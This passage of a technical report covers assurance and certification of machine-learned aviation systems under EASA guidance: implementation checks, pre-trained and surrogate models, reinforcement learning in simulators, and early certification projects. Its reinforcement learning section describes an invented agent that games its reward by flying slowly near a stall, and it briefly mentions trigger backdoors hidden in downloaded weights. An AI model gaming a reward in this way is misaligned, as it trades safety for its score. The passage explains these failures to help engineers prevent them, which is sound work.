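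Valot and colleagues criticise IMP-08 for limiting verification to the test set, which they say may be neither sufficient nor appropriate to check an implementation. The criticism seems fair, because developers choose test images to represent what the camera will see, while conversion faults depend on numerical conditions such as very large values inside the network. Images that cause those conditions may not resemble a normal approach.

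### Preparing the picture on the ground and in the air

Even an exact copy of the network can give wrong answers if its input images are processed differently from the training images. On the ground, Python code decodes, crops, resizes and normalises each image, while on the aircraft separately written C code or a camera chip does this. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the machine-learning constituent in the industry draft includes the data processing a model needs to run, so this processing falls within the same assurance effort as the network.

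The aircraft software often differs from the training environment in mundane ways. It may read colours in the order blue, green, red when the network was trained on red, green, blue. It may use normalisation constants from an older data release. The recorded training images may also have been compressed when the live camera signal is not, so the training data lacked the camera's raw noise.

Cropping can cause a less obvious mismatch. The training loader can use the labels to choose random windows that always contain the runway. The aircraft software has no labels, so it needs another rule, perhaps one based on the aircraft's position and heading. If that rule sometimes cuts off a corner of the runway, the detector will receive images unlike any in its training data.

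To compare the trained model with the version on the aircraft computer, the team should give both the camera's raw output and let each prepare the picture with its own code. Feeding both the same prepared array would hide any differences in how they prepare the picture. If the results differ, the team can compare the prepared pictures to see whether the preparation or the network caused the difference.

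### Exact and approximate copies in the draft standard

The unpublished ED-324/ARP6983 drafts put a document called the machine learning model description between training and implementation. Valot and colleagues describe it as a precise record of the model that leaves out training matters such as the loss function and the learning rate. The programmers' implementation has to preserve the description's meaning, or semantics. If it does, the team doesn't need to repeat the end-of-training verification on the aircraft computer.

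How closely the result must match is open to interpretation. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues took the draft to mean that the aircraft computer should reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. Valot and colleagues, writing two years later, accept an approximate copy that keeps the verified properties. They distinguish four levels of detail in a description:

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still differ |
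| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The mathematical function of each operation | Number formats and all rounding |
| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range (such as 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers) | The order of additions |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | How the hardware rounds |
| 3 | The hardware unit and rounding rule for each operation | Nothing, so the outputs match bit for bit |

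Level 3 makes the comparison simple, but the team would have to reverse-engineer its training framework, and the work would apply to only one version of that framework. The team can stop at a lower level if the trained model has enough margin to absorb the remaining differences.

Valot and colleagues tested two small networks, one that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight and another that estimates mechanical loads. They ran the 32-bit versions as C code on a T1042, a processor for embedded systems, and tried lower precisions on an Intel server.

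| Number format | Weight estimator: largest difference (tolerance 0.008) | Load estimator: largest difference (tolerance 0.015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
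| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The 14-bit failure looks odd because 0.01 is below 0.015, but the published difference may have been cut to one digit. No run used 8 bits, and the 10-bit versions failed, so a detector team can't assume that 8 bits will be enough.

The tolerance of 0.008 is also less safe than it looks. It comes from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. The weight estimator scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, which leaves a margin of 0.011. Valot and colleagues calculate how much of that margin a difference of ε could use as

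(ε² + 2ε · |average error|) / variance of the true values

With an average error of 0.017 and a variance of about 0.031, the tolerance ε is 0.008. But positive and negative errors cancel in an average. If conversion made every existing error larger, the formula would have to use the average size of the errors, 0.053, and the tolerance would fall to about 0.003. The 32-bit version passes easily with either tolerance, while the 16-bit floating-point version is right at the limit.

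### A safety profile for ONNX

ONNX is the obvious candidate for the model description because most training frameworks can export it. Valot and colleagues judge that it more or less reaches level 0, though some operators lack critical details. They judge that it falls short of level 1 because it doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF, which has a more formal specification and a readable text file, making it easier for an auditor to trace the generated code back to the model. They still had to add a formal description of the order in which operations run.

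A working group in the ONNX community, SONNX (Safe ONNX), is writing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* called the group "still embryonic" in January 2025. At the DATE conference in 2026, Jenn's *W03.3 SONNX* presented first results and described the aim as meeting industrial and safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the French research centres ONERA and CEA among the members, and reports that conferences accepted two papers from the group in 2026, one on individual operators and one on whole graphs.

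The code published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then specifies it mathematically in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. A lower-level version is proved to match the specification, and C code is extracted from that version. Critical Software suggests using such code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. The detector's team could run its optimised convolution and the reference on the same inputs and investigate any difference above the tolerance, without relying on PyTorch for the correct answer.

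DATE's *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning* describes Aidge, an open-source framework for putting networks on embedded computers, as an early adopter of the safety profile. The published proofs cover only some operators, and the only complete network in the proof code is a logistic regression, a very simple model. For now, a team that describes its runway detector in ONNX has to specify the missing details itself for each operator and agree them with EASA.

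## Pre-trained models and simulated training environments

So far, the runway detector's team has trained its own network on its own photographs. Many teams would rather start from a network that a company or university has trained, in which case the training records belong to that organisation and may not exist. Other teams train their network in a simulator because it has to act rather than recognise, and they have no photographs for it to learn from.

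### Taking over someone else's network

Issue 02 of EASA's non-binding guidance, from March 2024, groups open-source models with commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) models. Under Objective RU-01, the applicant carries out an impact assessment before building such a model into a constituent. The assessment compares the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain (ODD) and performance with what the new application needs. It also considers whether the technical documentation is adequate for the assurance level, what level of development the application requires, and whether a licence restricts the model's use.

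Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions to confirm that they suit the constituent's requirements and architecture. Under RU-03, it analyses the functions it won't use and prepares to deactivate them. For example, a team might buy a network that marks runways, taxiways and other aircraft, but need only the runways. A developer of conventional software can show that a deactivated function never runs, but most of a network's weights serve every function. ResNet-50, a common network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, has about 25.6 million weights, and deleting the whole final layer, which produces the categories, would remove only 2 million of them (8%). The team can stop the taxiway outputs from reaching the pilots, but the calculations behind them would mostly continue.

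EASA distinguishes category 1 models, which the applicant still has to convert into an inference model, from category 2 models, which come with an inference model that the supplier has verified on a target platform. It separately addresses transfer learning, in which the applicant retrains an existing network on new data.

| Objectives | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transfer learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
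| DM-01 to DM-05: collecting, labelling and preparing data | Test data only | Test data only | All the new data (DM-05 may not be needed) |
| DM-06: splitting the data | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| LM-01: model architecture | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| LM-02: requirements for learning | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11: training, reproducibility and learning stability | Supplier's documentation | Supplier's documentation | Apply |
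| LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15: testing and describing the trained model | Apply | Don't apply | Apply |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05: conversion and implementation | Apply | Don't apply | Apply |
| IMP-06 to IMP-11: verifying the inference model | Apply | Apply | Apply |

If the supplier's documentation is insufficient to show that LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11 are satisfied, those objectives apply to the applicant.

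Dropping LM-02 makes sense because applicants can't set requirements for training that has already finished. But applicants also identify the training environment under LM-02, and under LM-08 they compare the model's bias and variance with limits set under LM-02. For an off-the-shelf model, those limits exist only if the supplier recorded them.

In Category 2, there may be no earlier test score for the IMP-08 comparison, because the trained model's score comes from LM-09, which doesn't apply. A buyer could instead ask for the trained model's outputs on a few thousand images and compare them with the delivered library's outputs on the same images.

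### What the supplier would have to hand over

In this example, a team wants to rely on the supplier's documentation for an image network trained on photographs from the web. The middle column is an interpretation of the objectives, since EASA doesn't list the documents.

| Objective | Records from the supplier | Could the team manage without them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-03 | Versions of the framework, libraries and processors, and evidence for any tool that earns credit | Yes, if it takes no credit from the training |
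| LM-04 | A bound on the error for new images, with its assumptions | Yes, with a large test set of its own |
| LM-05 | Loss curves and validation scores | No |
| LM-06 | Any pruning or rounding after training, and its effect | Partly, because the weights may show that it happened but not what it changed |
| LM-07-SL | Scripts, settings, image list and results of repeated runs | No |
| LM-08 | Errors on the training images | Only with the training images |
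| LM-11 | Scores from runs with different seeds and altered data | No |

The team can't recover a missing record by studying the weights. For LM-05, LM-07-SL and LM-11, the team would have to repeat the training, which depends on whether the supplier published the images and scripts.

Published open models differ in whether an applicant can repeat their training. Many vision networks were trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled web photographs that researchers can obtain, and PyTorch's image library gives training commands for many of its ImageNet networks. A team could rerun this training and keep its own records. At two GPU-days a run, 20 seeds would take 40 GPU-days. However, ImageNet's terms of access restrict it to non-commercial research and education, so the licensing part of RU-01 might stop the project. OpenAI released CLIP's weights without the 400 million captioned web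 pictures used to train it, so an applicant can test CLIP but cannot repeat its training.

An open model generally comes with its architecture, its weights and a public benchmark score, which fall well short of the requirements in the table. I know of no popular open image model whose published records would meet them all.

Under EASA's objectives, the data quality requirements for an off-the-shelf model cover only the test set, so the applicant does not have to trace the supplier's training photographs to their sources. This is much less record-keeping than the team's own images require. It also makes the independence of the test set harder to show, because a runway photograph from a public website could be in the supplier's training data. The easiest protection is to test on pictures taken after the supplier released the weights.

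### Retraining a downloaded network

Most teams would adapt a general image network. Its early layers have usually learned to detect edges, colours and changes in brightness, which are also useful for runways. Engineers freeze those layers and train the later ones on their own images. EASA applies LM-01 to LM-15 to this process, along with the data objectives for the new images. RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the original network.

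Suppose the detector takes 4 million of its 5 million weights from a downloaded network and learns the rest from the 84,000 training images. The team can meet LM-05 with its own loss curves and LM-07-SL with its own repeated runs. But these records don't describe the training run that produced the downloaded 80% of the weights.

Read literally, the guidance gives teams an incentive to retrain part of a downloaded network instead of using it unchanged. A team that uses it unchanged needs the supplier's training records, while a team that retrains the last layer can treat the downloaded weights as starting values, which LM-02 covers under initialisation. RU-01's question about adequate documentation narrows this difference but doesn't specify how much documentation a starting network needs.

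The lenient reading has some logic, because nobody asks where random starting weights came from and the team still tests the finished detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe minimising reliance on the training environment as the preferred approach under EASA's guidance. However, an attacker could hide a response to a coloured panel in downloaded weights, which isn't possible with random ones, and that response might survive the retraining.

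Starting every run from the same pre-trained network also weakens the stability analysis under LM-11. If all 20 runs begin with the same 4 million frozen weights, their scores may agree closely because most of the network never changed. Repeating part of the analysis with a second downloaded network would show how much the detector depends on which network it starts from.

An applicant can also reuse its own approved model. If the team extends the detector to airports outside the original ODD, EASA calls this a change of installation. The team collects and prepares new data, and LM-04 to LM-15 apply again, but LM-01 to LM-03 normally stay as they were. Using the detector to find taxiways instead would be a change of application, and all the learning objectives would apply.

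### Networks that imitate a slower model

A surrogate model is a network trained to reproduce the results of a calculation that needs too much time or memory to run on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what appears to be one, a cruise-level adviser in which a compact network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm.

Under EASA's means of compliance for data independence, test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. The only exception EASA allows so far is for surrogate models, where some data sets, including the test set, may come entirely from a high-fidelity model.

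This is probably because the slower model defines the right answer. The team can also generate as many test cases as it has computing time for and draw them independently, which the runway team can't do with photographs. If one calculation takes 5 seconds, 64 processor cores finish 300,000 of them in about six and a half hours. If the network stays within its tolerance on all 300,000, then by the rule of three the team can be 95% confident that the network exceeds the tolerance on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs drawn the same way.

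That result describes only the network's agreement with the model. The error in flight has two parts:

|network − aircraft| ≤ |network − model| + |model − aircraft|

If a network predicts fuel burn to within 0.5% of the model, and the model is within 2% of measured fuel burn, the prediction can be off by 2.5%, but a test against the model measures only the 0.5%. The exception therefore depends on the model being "high-fidelity", and the applicant needs separate evidence of that, normally from flight tests.

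Random sampling can also miss a small region where the network goes wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that no finite test set can certify a network over its whole input space, and proposes formal proof as a remedy. Its example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained networks to replace the system's large table of precomputed advice, and a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early versions of the networks. Such a proof covers every input in a stated region, including those between the table's entries, but only for the specified property.

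The exception doesn't apply to the runway detector. The detector must mark real runways, so a program that draws artificial ones doesn't define the correct output.

### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) compares the process to human trial and error. The training program adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over time. An untrained agent's errors are dangerous in a real aircraft, so nearly all training takes place in a simulator.

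Here is an invented controller that keeps an aircraft at the right height on approach. Once a second, it reads the height error x and commands a correction of k times x, where training chooses k. If the simulated aircraft responds at once, the next error is

x_next = x − k·x = (1 − k)·x

The best choice is k = 1, which removes the error in one second. Now suppose that on the real aircraft each correction uses a measurement that is one second old:

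x_next = x − k·x_previous

With k = 1 and an initial error of 10 metres, the errors in metres are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on, repeating indefinitely. If k is greater than 1, the errors grow. The controller would still get a perfect score in the original simulator, because the simulator lacks the delay in testing as well as in training. The loader that shifted every label hid the runway detector's error from its tests in the same way.

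A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random, a technique called domain randomisation. If some training flights have the delay and others don't, the agent needs a k that works for both. Without the delay, the error shrinks each second by a factor of 1 − k. With the delay, the long-run factor is √k (for k above 0.25). The two factors are equal, at about 0.62, when k ≈ 0.38. Reducing an error by 90% then takes about five seconds instead of one. The controller is safer but slower, and the range of delays in the simulator is now a design decision that needs justifying.

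*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), a study of military flight control, notes that a controller can pass the usual stability checks, which use a simplified linear model of the aircraft, and still be unstable at some flight condition. A large enough safety margin could compensate but would reduce performance. The study concludes that extensive random simulation is needed before a flight test. It also compares a fully learned controller with one in which learning only adjusts the gains of a conventional design. The gain-adjusting controller performed worse, but a developer could limit the adjustments to preserve the linear margins and follow a certification procedure similar to today's, which seems worth the lower performance for an airliner.

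### What takes the place of the data set

| Runway detector | Controller trained in a simulator | Example fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Situations that the simulator calculates from the agent's actions | Missing one-second delay |
| Labels | Reward function | Reward for the wrong behaviour |
| Images across the ODD | Scenarios across the ODD | No light aircraft in strong gusts |
| Airports kept for testing | Separate scenarios, preferably with another simulator or real flights | Same simulator fault in training and testing |
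| Image manifest and hashes | Simulator version, scenario settings, seeds and saved weights | Nobody can recreate a training flight |

Unlike a photograph, a simulated flight changes with the network being trained, because it depends on the agent's actions, which depend on its weights at that moment. To recreate the 40,000th flight of a training run, the team needs both the seed and the weights from that point in training, or it has to repeat the whole run exactly.

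A reward function can look reasonable and still teach unsafe behaviour. Suppose the controller also sets the speed and earns 1 point for every second within 10 metres of the correct path and 20 points for reaching the runway. An approach from 3 to 0.5 nautical miles takes 64 seconds at 140 knots and earns 84 points. At 120 knots it takes 75 seconds and earns 95. The agent learns to fly slowly, closer to a stall, and its average reward rises. The team should therefore judge the controller by measures that are not part of the reward, such as speed margin and touchdown position. LM-02 already calls for the link between the loss function and the performance measures, and the same should apply to reward functions.

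Under LM-16, EASA expects the evaluation of a trained model to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. With six parameters (wind speed, wind direction, gusts, weight, balance and temperature) and ten ranges for each, there are 15 pairs of parameters and 1,500 combinations of two ranges. A random scenario has a 1% chance of matching any particular combination, so 1,000 random scenarios will almost certainly cover all 1,500. However, the same scenarios would miss about 7,400 of the 20,000 combinations of three ranges. The team should therefore deliberately add cases that combine three conditions, such as a light aircraft with poor balance in strong gusts.

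The list of scenarios also doesn't show which situations the agent encountered in training. A controller that quickly learns to stay within 5 metres of the path gets little practice in recovering from 50 metres, even over years of simulated flight. The team has to record those situations and start some flights far from the path.

### Evidence that the simulator is accurate

If a team takes certification credit for test results from a simulator, LM-03 would call for qualifying the simulator. As a verification tool, it would need only TQL-5 at level C. The main requirement to test would be that it behaves like the aircraft, which the team can show only with measurements from real flights.

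The most detailed recent example comes from air traffic control. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of the upper airspace controlled by NATS, the UK's main air navigation provider. It divides fidelity into separate claims, each with its own evidence. One is that average predicted flight paths match real data closely enough. Another concerns the simulator NATS uses to train controllers. The developers have that simulator's code, so they can compare the digital twin with known solutions and look for errors from numerical approximation or from translating the code into another language.

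*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes part of the evidence for a digital twin that reproduces 31 exercises from the NATS assessment course. Trainee controllers had run each exercise 32 times on the in-house simulator, giving different instructions each time, so the developers could compare the two systems across many versions of the same situation. This tests the twin better than matching one recorded flight would, because an agent will also give instructions that no human gave.

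Parts of the digital twin are learned from data, and the framework applies EASA's W-shaped process to them. A developer can therefore need learning assurance for the simulator before starting on the agent. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the simulator draws on more than 20 million flights, and an agent trained in it has completed a simulation-based qualification with humans in the loop. The agent works on the ground, recommending turns and altitude changes, so the work is useful as a method but not as a precedent for flight controls.

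Airborne studies usually present flight tests instead of an assurance case. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a drone controller in the open-source simulator Flightmare and then flew the aerobatics on a real drone. The simulations ran on a desktop computer with an RTX 2060 graphics card, and the drone used a Jetson Orin NX, a small embedded computer. Training also used an automatic curriculum, which changes the difficulty as the agent improves, so a certification team would have to record the curriculum along with the scenarios. Successful flights show that the simulator was good enough for those manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about rare failures, since even 300 flights without one would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 100.

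### Guidance still to come

Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA's papers had not yet fully addressed reinforcement learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

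EASA addresses pre-trained models and simulated training environments in Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which covers only the foreword and introduction, reports that learning assurance now concerns the correctness, completeness and representativeness of scenarios as well as of training data. Scenarios would then have to be specified, verified and kept under configuration control. The post also reports that the draft would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation. This second-hand, general account doesn't settle how much a supplier must document or how an applicant shows that a simulator is faithful enough.

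Academic proposals address reinforcement learning in more detail. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, from TU Delft, bases its requirements on criticality and autonomy, and covers the choice of algorithm, the agent's actions, the environment and the hazards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. An applicant could borrow the structure of either, but neither is an accepted means of compliance.

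The ED-324 draft won't help either, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a companion report for June 2027, but it is a gap analysis, which identifies what a standard lacks, so requirements that a developer could apply would have to come later. Until then, a team that wants to fly a controller trained in a simulator has to negotiate with the authority over what evidence its project needs.

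## What happened when developers tried to meet the requirements

Developers began trying out EASA's objectives while the agency was still drafting them. Nobody has published a complete account for a system like the runway detector, so the evidence comes from partial attempts, mostly on systems that are simpler or do little harm if they fail. Companies seeking approval, or people working with them, wrote many of the accounts, and they have reasons to conclude that the requirements can be met.

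### Low-criticality systems

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, from the Technical University of Munich and a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, avoid most of the difficulty by placing training at system level, before the software project begins. The programmers receive the trained network as a finished design, which serves as their low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the network's weights. Testers check the inference software against the written requirements the team used to develop the network.

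They reject the alternative of treating the weights as a data file that the software loads, because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a small configuration table but not for a large network. They also conclude that the planning, configuration management and quality assurance processes work for machine learning at any assurance level.

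Their approach removes the training environment from the scope of the software standard without making it more reliable. A level D runway detector whose labels are all four pixels too low could meet all 26 objectives, unless someone tested it against independently measured corners.

The objectives for low-level requirements apply only above level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and others therefore changed the architecture of an example system, a network that detects and classifies airport signs, when they upgraded it from level D to level C. In their 2023 paper, *Runway Sign Classifier*, they use two dissimilar networks for the same task, an established way to build a more critical function from less critical parts.

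If each network misreads one sign in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same sign only once in 10,000. However, two networks can share labels, a data loader and a numerical library. If a labelling mistake causes both to misread a kind of sign that makes up 1 in 500 of those the aircraft meets, they will misread the same sign at least 20 times as often as calculated. A team that relies on dissimilar networks therefore has to show that their training environments differ too, or check the shared parts more carefully.

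The 2025 proposal *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* includes an academic trial on Air Sight, a level D system that classifies military and civilian vehicles for the crew of a surveillance aircraft. Researchers in Hyderabad fine-tuned its YOLOv8 object detector on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

The model met its accuracy requirements, although it did better on some classes than others and got worse with noise and changing conditions. But some images had no record of lighting or weather, which lowered the data set's score. The checks also found images with unusual lighting, and without lighting records, a team can't easily tell how many more such images it needs.

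Version control covered major changes to the model and the data, but the project had no structured process for updating the system after certification. It would have needed one, because monitoring showed that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its data.

Under the method's scoring, a score of 80 out of 100 earns the label "Strong Assurance". If the four processes had equal weights, a project that scored 95 on three of them and 40 on configuration management would average 81 and still earn that label.

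### A simple function with a known right answer

Researchers at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, applied EASA's objectives to a neural network trained to reproduce the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. Surrogate models like this ought to be the easiest case for the objectives, because the slower model supplies both the data and the right answers. *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* describes the task as relatively simple, but still reports ambiguous definitions, prohibitive amounts of computation and very limited theoretical guarantees. It recommends caution about general advice on trustworthy machine learning.

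An invented example shows how the costs can arise. Suppose a surrogate has 10,000 weights in three layers, and each answer counts as either inside or outside a tolerance. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility in the classical bound on the generalisation gap, is roughly

d ≈ 10,000 × 3 × log(10,000) ≈ 280,000

The bound guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only with about 34 billion training examples. A GPU that processes 10 million examples a second would take nearly an hour for one pass and four days for 100 passes. Repeating the training with 20 seeds for the stability analysis would take about 80 days. Testing the finished network on 300,000 fresh examples would take a fraction of a second. EASA accepts bounds from testing for now, so testing is the more sensible choice.

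Werner (2025) had better results with a different set of objectives in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a master's thesis supervised at the German Aerospace Center. He worked on PYCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system in which neural networks replace large tables of advice to save memory. He found that most requirements of the objectives he examined were achievable. Those objectives concerned the description of the system and its operating conditions, which comes before any training.

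Even so, Werner had to adapt a table format from an ISO standard for road vehicles, because EASA describes the properties that an ODD should have but gives no format for writing one. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use, including the one from EASA's MLEAP project. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents the framework as a step towards a complete approach. Two competent teams could still describe the same system at very different levels of detail and so collect very different data.

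### Objectives that did not apply

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace* (2024), applied EASA's objectives to ADIMA, which automatically detects peripheral devices in integrated modular avionics (shared computers that run several aircraft functions). The University of Stuttgart team considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. They report that ADIMA complied with EASA's development process and met key objectives, but that many objectives did not apply because of "the human-centric design". This is probably because much of the guidance concerns systems that assist or work with people, and ADIMA has little contact with anyone.

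An applicant who reports meeting 90% of the applicable objectives may therefore have met few of the important ones, or nearly all of them. The level A use has a more basic problem, because EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B.

The team also assessed ADIMA with the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. It replaces a long list of objectives with three properties:

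- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant argues that each property holds and looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Luettig and colleagues found several defeaters in the machine-learning technology they used. Innocuity is the difficult property for a neural network, because a reviewer can't separate the weights that the defined behaviour requires from the rest. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics maker, listed the same difficulty in a presentation, asking how to show "that no unintended behavior has been introduced during the training process".

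Work on the Overarching Properties has continued in the United States. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied the properties to an AI-assisted runway alignment system. They used safety assessments at several levels to identify failure conditions that arise from the nature of machine learning.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis from the Polytechnic University of Turin, uses another runway alignment system as its example. Dalla Corte worked with Leonardo's helicopter division, a potential applicant. The thesis focuses on setting performance requirements for a network that predicts a number, in this case for changes in the helicopter's trajectory. Its main measure is the exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error is above a threshold.

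The exceedance rate, the share of predictions with errors above a threshold, reveals large errors that an average can hide. An average error of 0.5 degrees could mean that every prediction is off by 0.5 degrees, or that one in 40 is off by 20 degrees and the rest are exact. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the exceedance rate is zero in the first case and 2.5% in the second. Dalla Corte proposes a global requirement, a local one (presumably so that a good overall result can't hide a bad region) and an operational tolerance. Dalla Corte leaves converting the results into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

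An evaluation script that drops difficult cases would lower the exceedance rate too, so the script still needs checking.

### The traffic detector

The attempt that went furthest began with two joint projects by EASA and Daedalean. The second, described in a report by Cima and colleagues, used a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. Six of the report's 13 named authors worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean. EASA wrote its first concept paper at the same time, and according to the report, each activity benefited from the other. A regulator has to learn from those who build these systems, but here a future applicant helped shape the guidance for its own product. The report concludes that the two projects investigated every step of the W-shaped process. This is a weaker claim than compliance, and the report's disclaimer rules out any expectation of certification.

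Daedalean also ran a project with the FAA on landing guidance. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, one aim was to assess the W-shaped process, and the system found runways in flight tests whether or not they had been in its training data.

The formal certification project started in December 2021. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* says that Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design, with EASA validating the project at the same time. The product, PilotEye, warns pilots of small aeroplanes about traffic that other equipment may miss, such as gliders and drones. A helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, followed. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported in May 2025 that Daedalean had applied to EASA to certify it. The target for both versions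 is level C, the same as for the runway detector.

EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition of 19 April 2022, sets out what such projects must show. The document is three pages long, and its requirement is essentially one sentence. The applicant must comply with each applicable objective in the main chapter of the concept paper, then in Issue 01, and plan the development accordingly. EASA attached no means of compliance, so the applicant had only the concept paper and discussions with the agency for guidance on questions such as how to qualify a training environment.

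The 2022 condition refers to the specifications for small aeroplanes. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, also described work on special conditions for large aeroplanes. He said that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector once it was in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that, in early projects, the model must learn from labelled data before it flies, and a learned component gets no reduction in assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

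The expected approval date moved several times. Daedalean originally planned for level C certification in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. In June 2025, AIN reported that delegations from both authorities had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of the year. The four audits usually cover plans, development, verification and final results, in that order. CAPA reports that Soudain estimated early 2026.

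In October 2025, AOPA, the US pilots' association, described PilotEye as still in certification. In January 2026, Destinus (2026), a European defence company, announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus says in the announcement that Daedalean will keep supporting civil aviation, but most of the text concerns missiles, drones and military navigation, and Daedalean's former chief executive now runs military programmes. In the company description at the end, Destinus calls Daedalean's technologies "certified" without naming a certificate, so the description is weak evidence that one exists.

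Little is public about the project's costs. The two joint projects with EASA took about ten months each, and five years have passed since the application that followed them. According to a product listing on SourceHere, Ailumina Vista has had more than 1,200 hours of flight tests. Even if the detector made no serious error in that time, the rule of three would only put the error rate below one per 400 hours, far short of what a major failure condition requires. The flight tests are more useful for checking that the training and test images resemble the images the camera captures in service.

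### Certified systems as of December 2026

There appears to be no public record of an approval for PilotEye, Ailumina Vista or any other airborne system that its maker or an authority describes as machine-learned. In October 2024, Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow a first certification in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, describes demonstrations and rulemaking but no certified product.

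In July 2026, EASA approved a runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliners, after Brazil's authority had done so. This could easily be mistaken for the first approval of an AI application, because Dubois's undated *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that such systems might be the first, followed by traffic detection. But two reports on the Embraer system do not mention machine learning. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers to "predictive algorithms", and Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) lists the inputs as speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition.

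A system with those inputs doesn't need it. The distance an aircraft takes to stop at constant deceleration is

distance = v² / (2a)

An aircraft decelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs about 1,120 metres to stop from 130 knots and about 1,300 metres from 140 knots. A real system also corrects for weight and runway condition, but engineers can write those corrections as requirements and trace them to code. Unless Embraer or EASA says otherwise, the approval is not evidence about learning assurance.

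In the United States, the clearest progress is an agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA on how to show that a cruise-level adviser meets the requirements. They chose this level D function because the pilot can ignore its advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company first gave the FAA a paper describing the network and its ODD, the data and how it was collected, the training procedure with its tools and settings, and the test results. The two sides then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, its equivalent of EASA's Certification Review Item.

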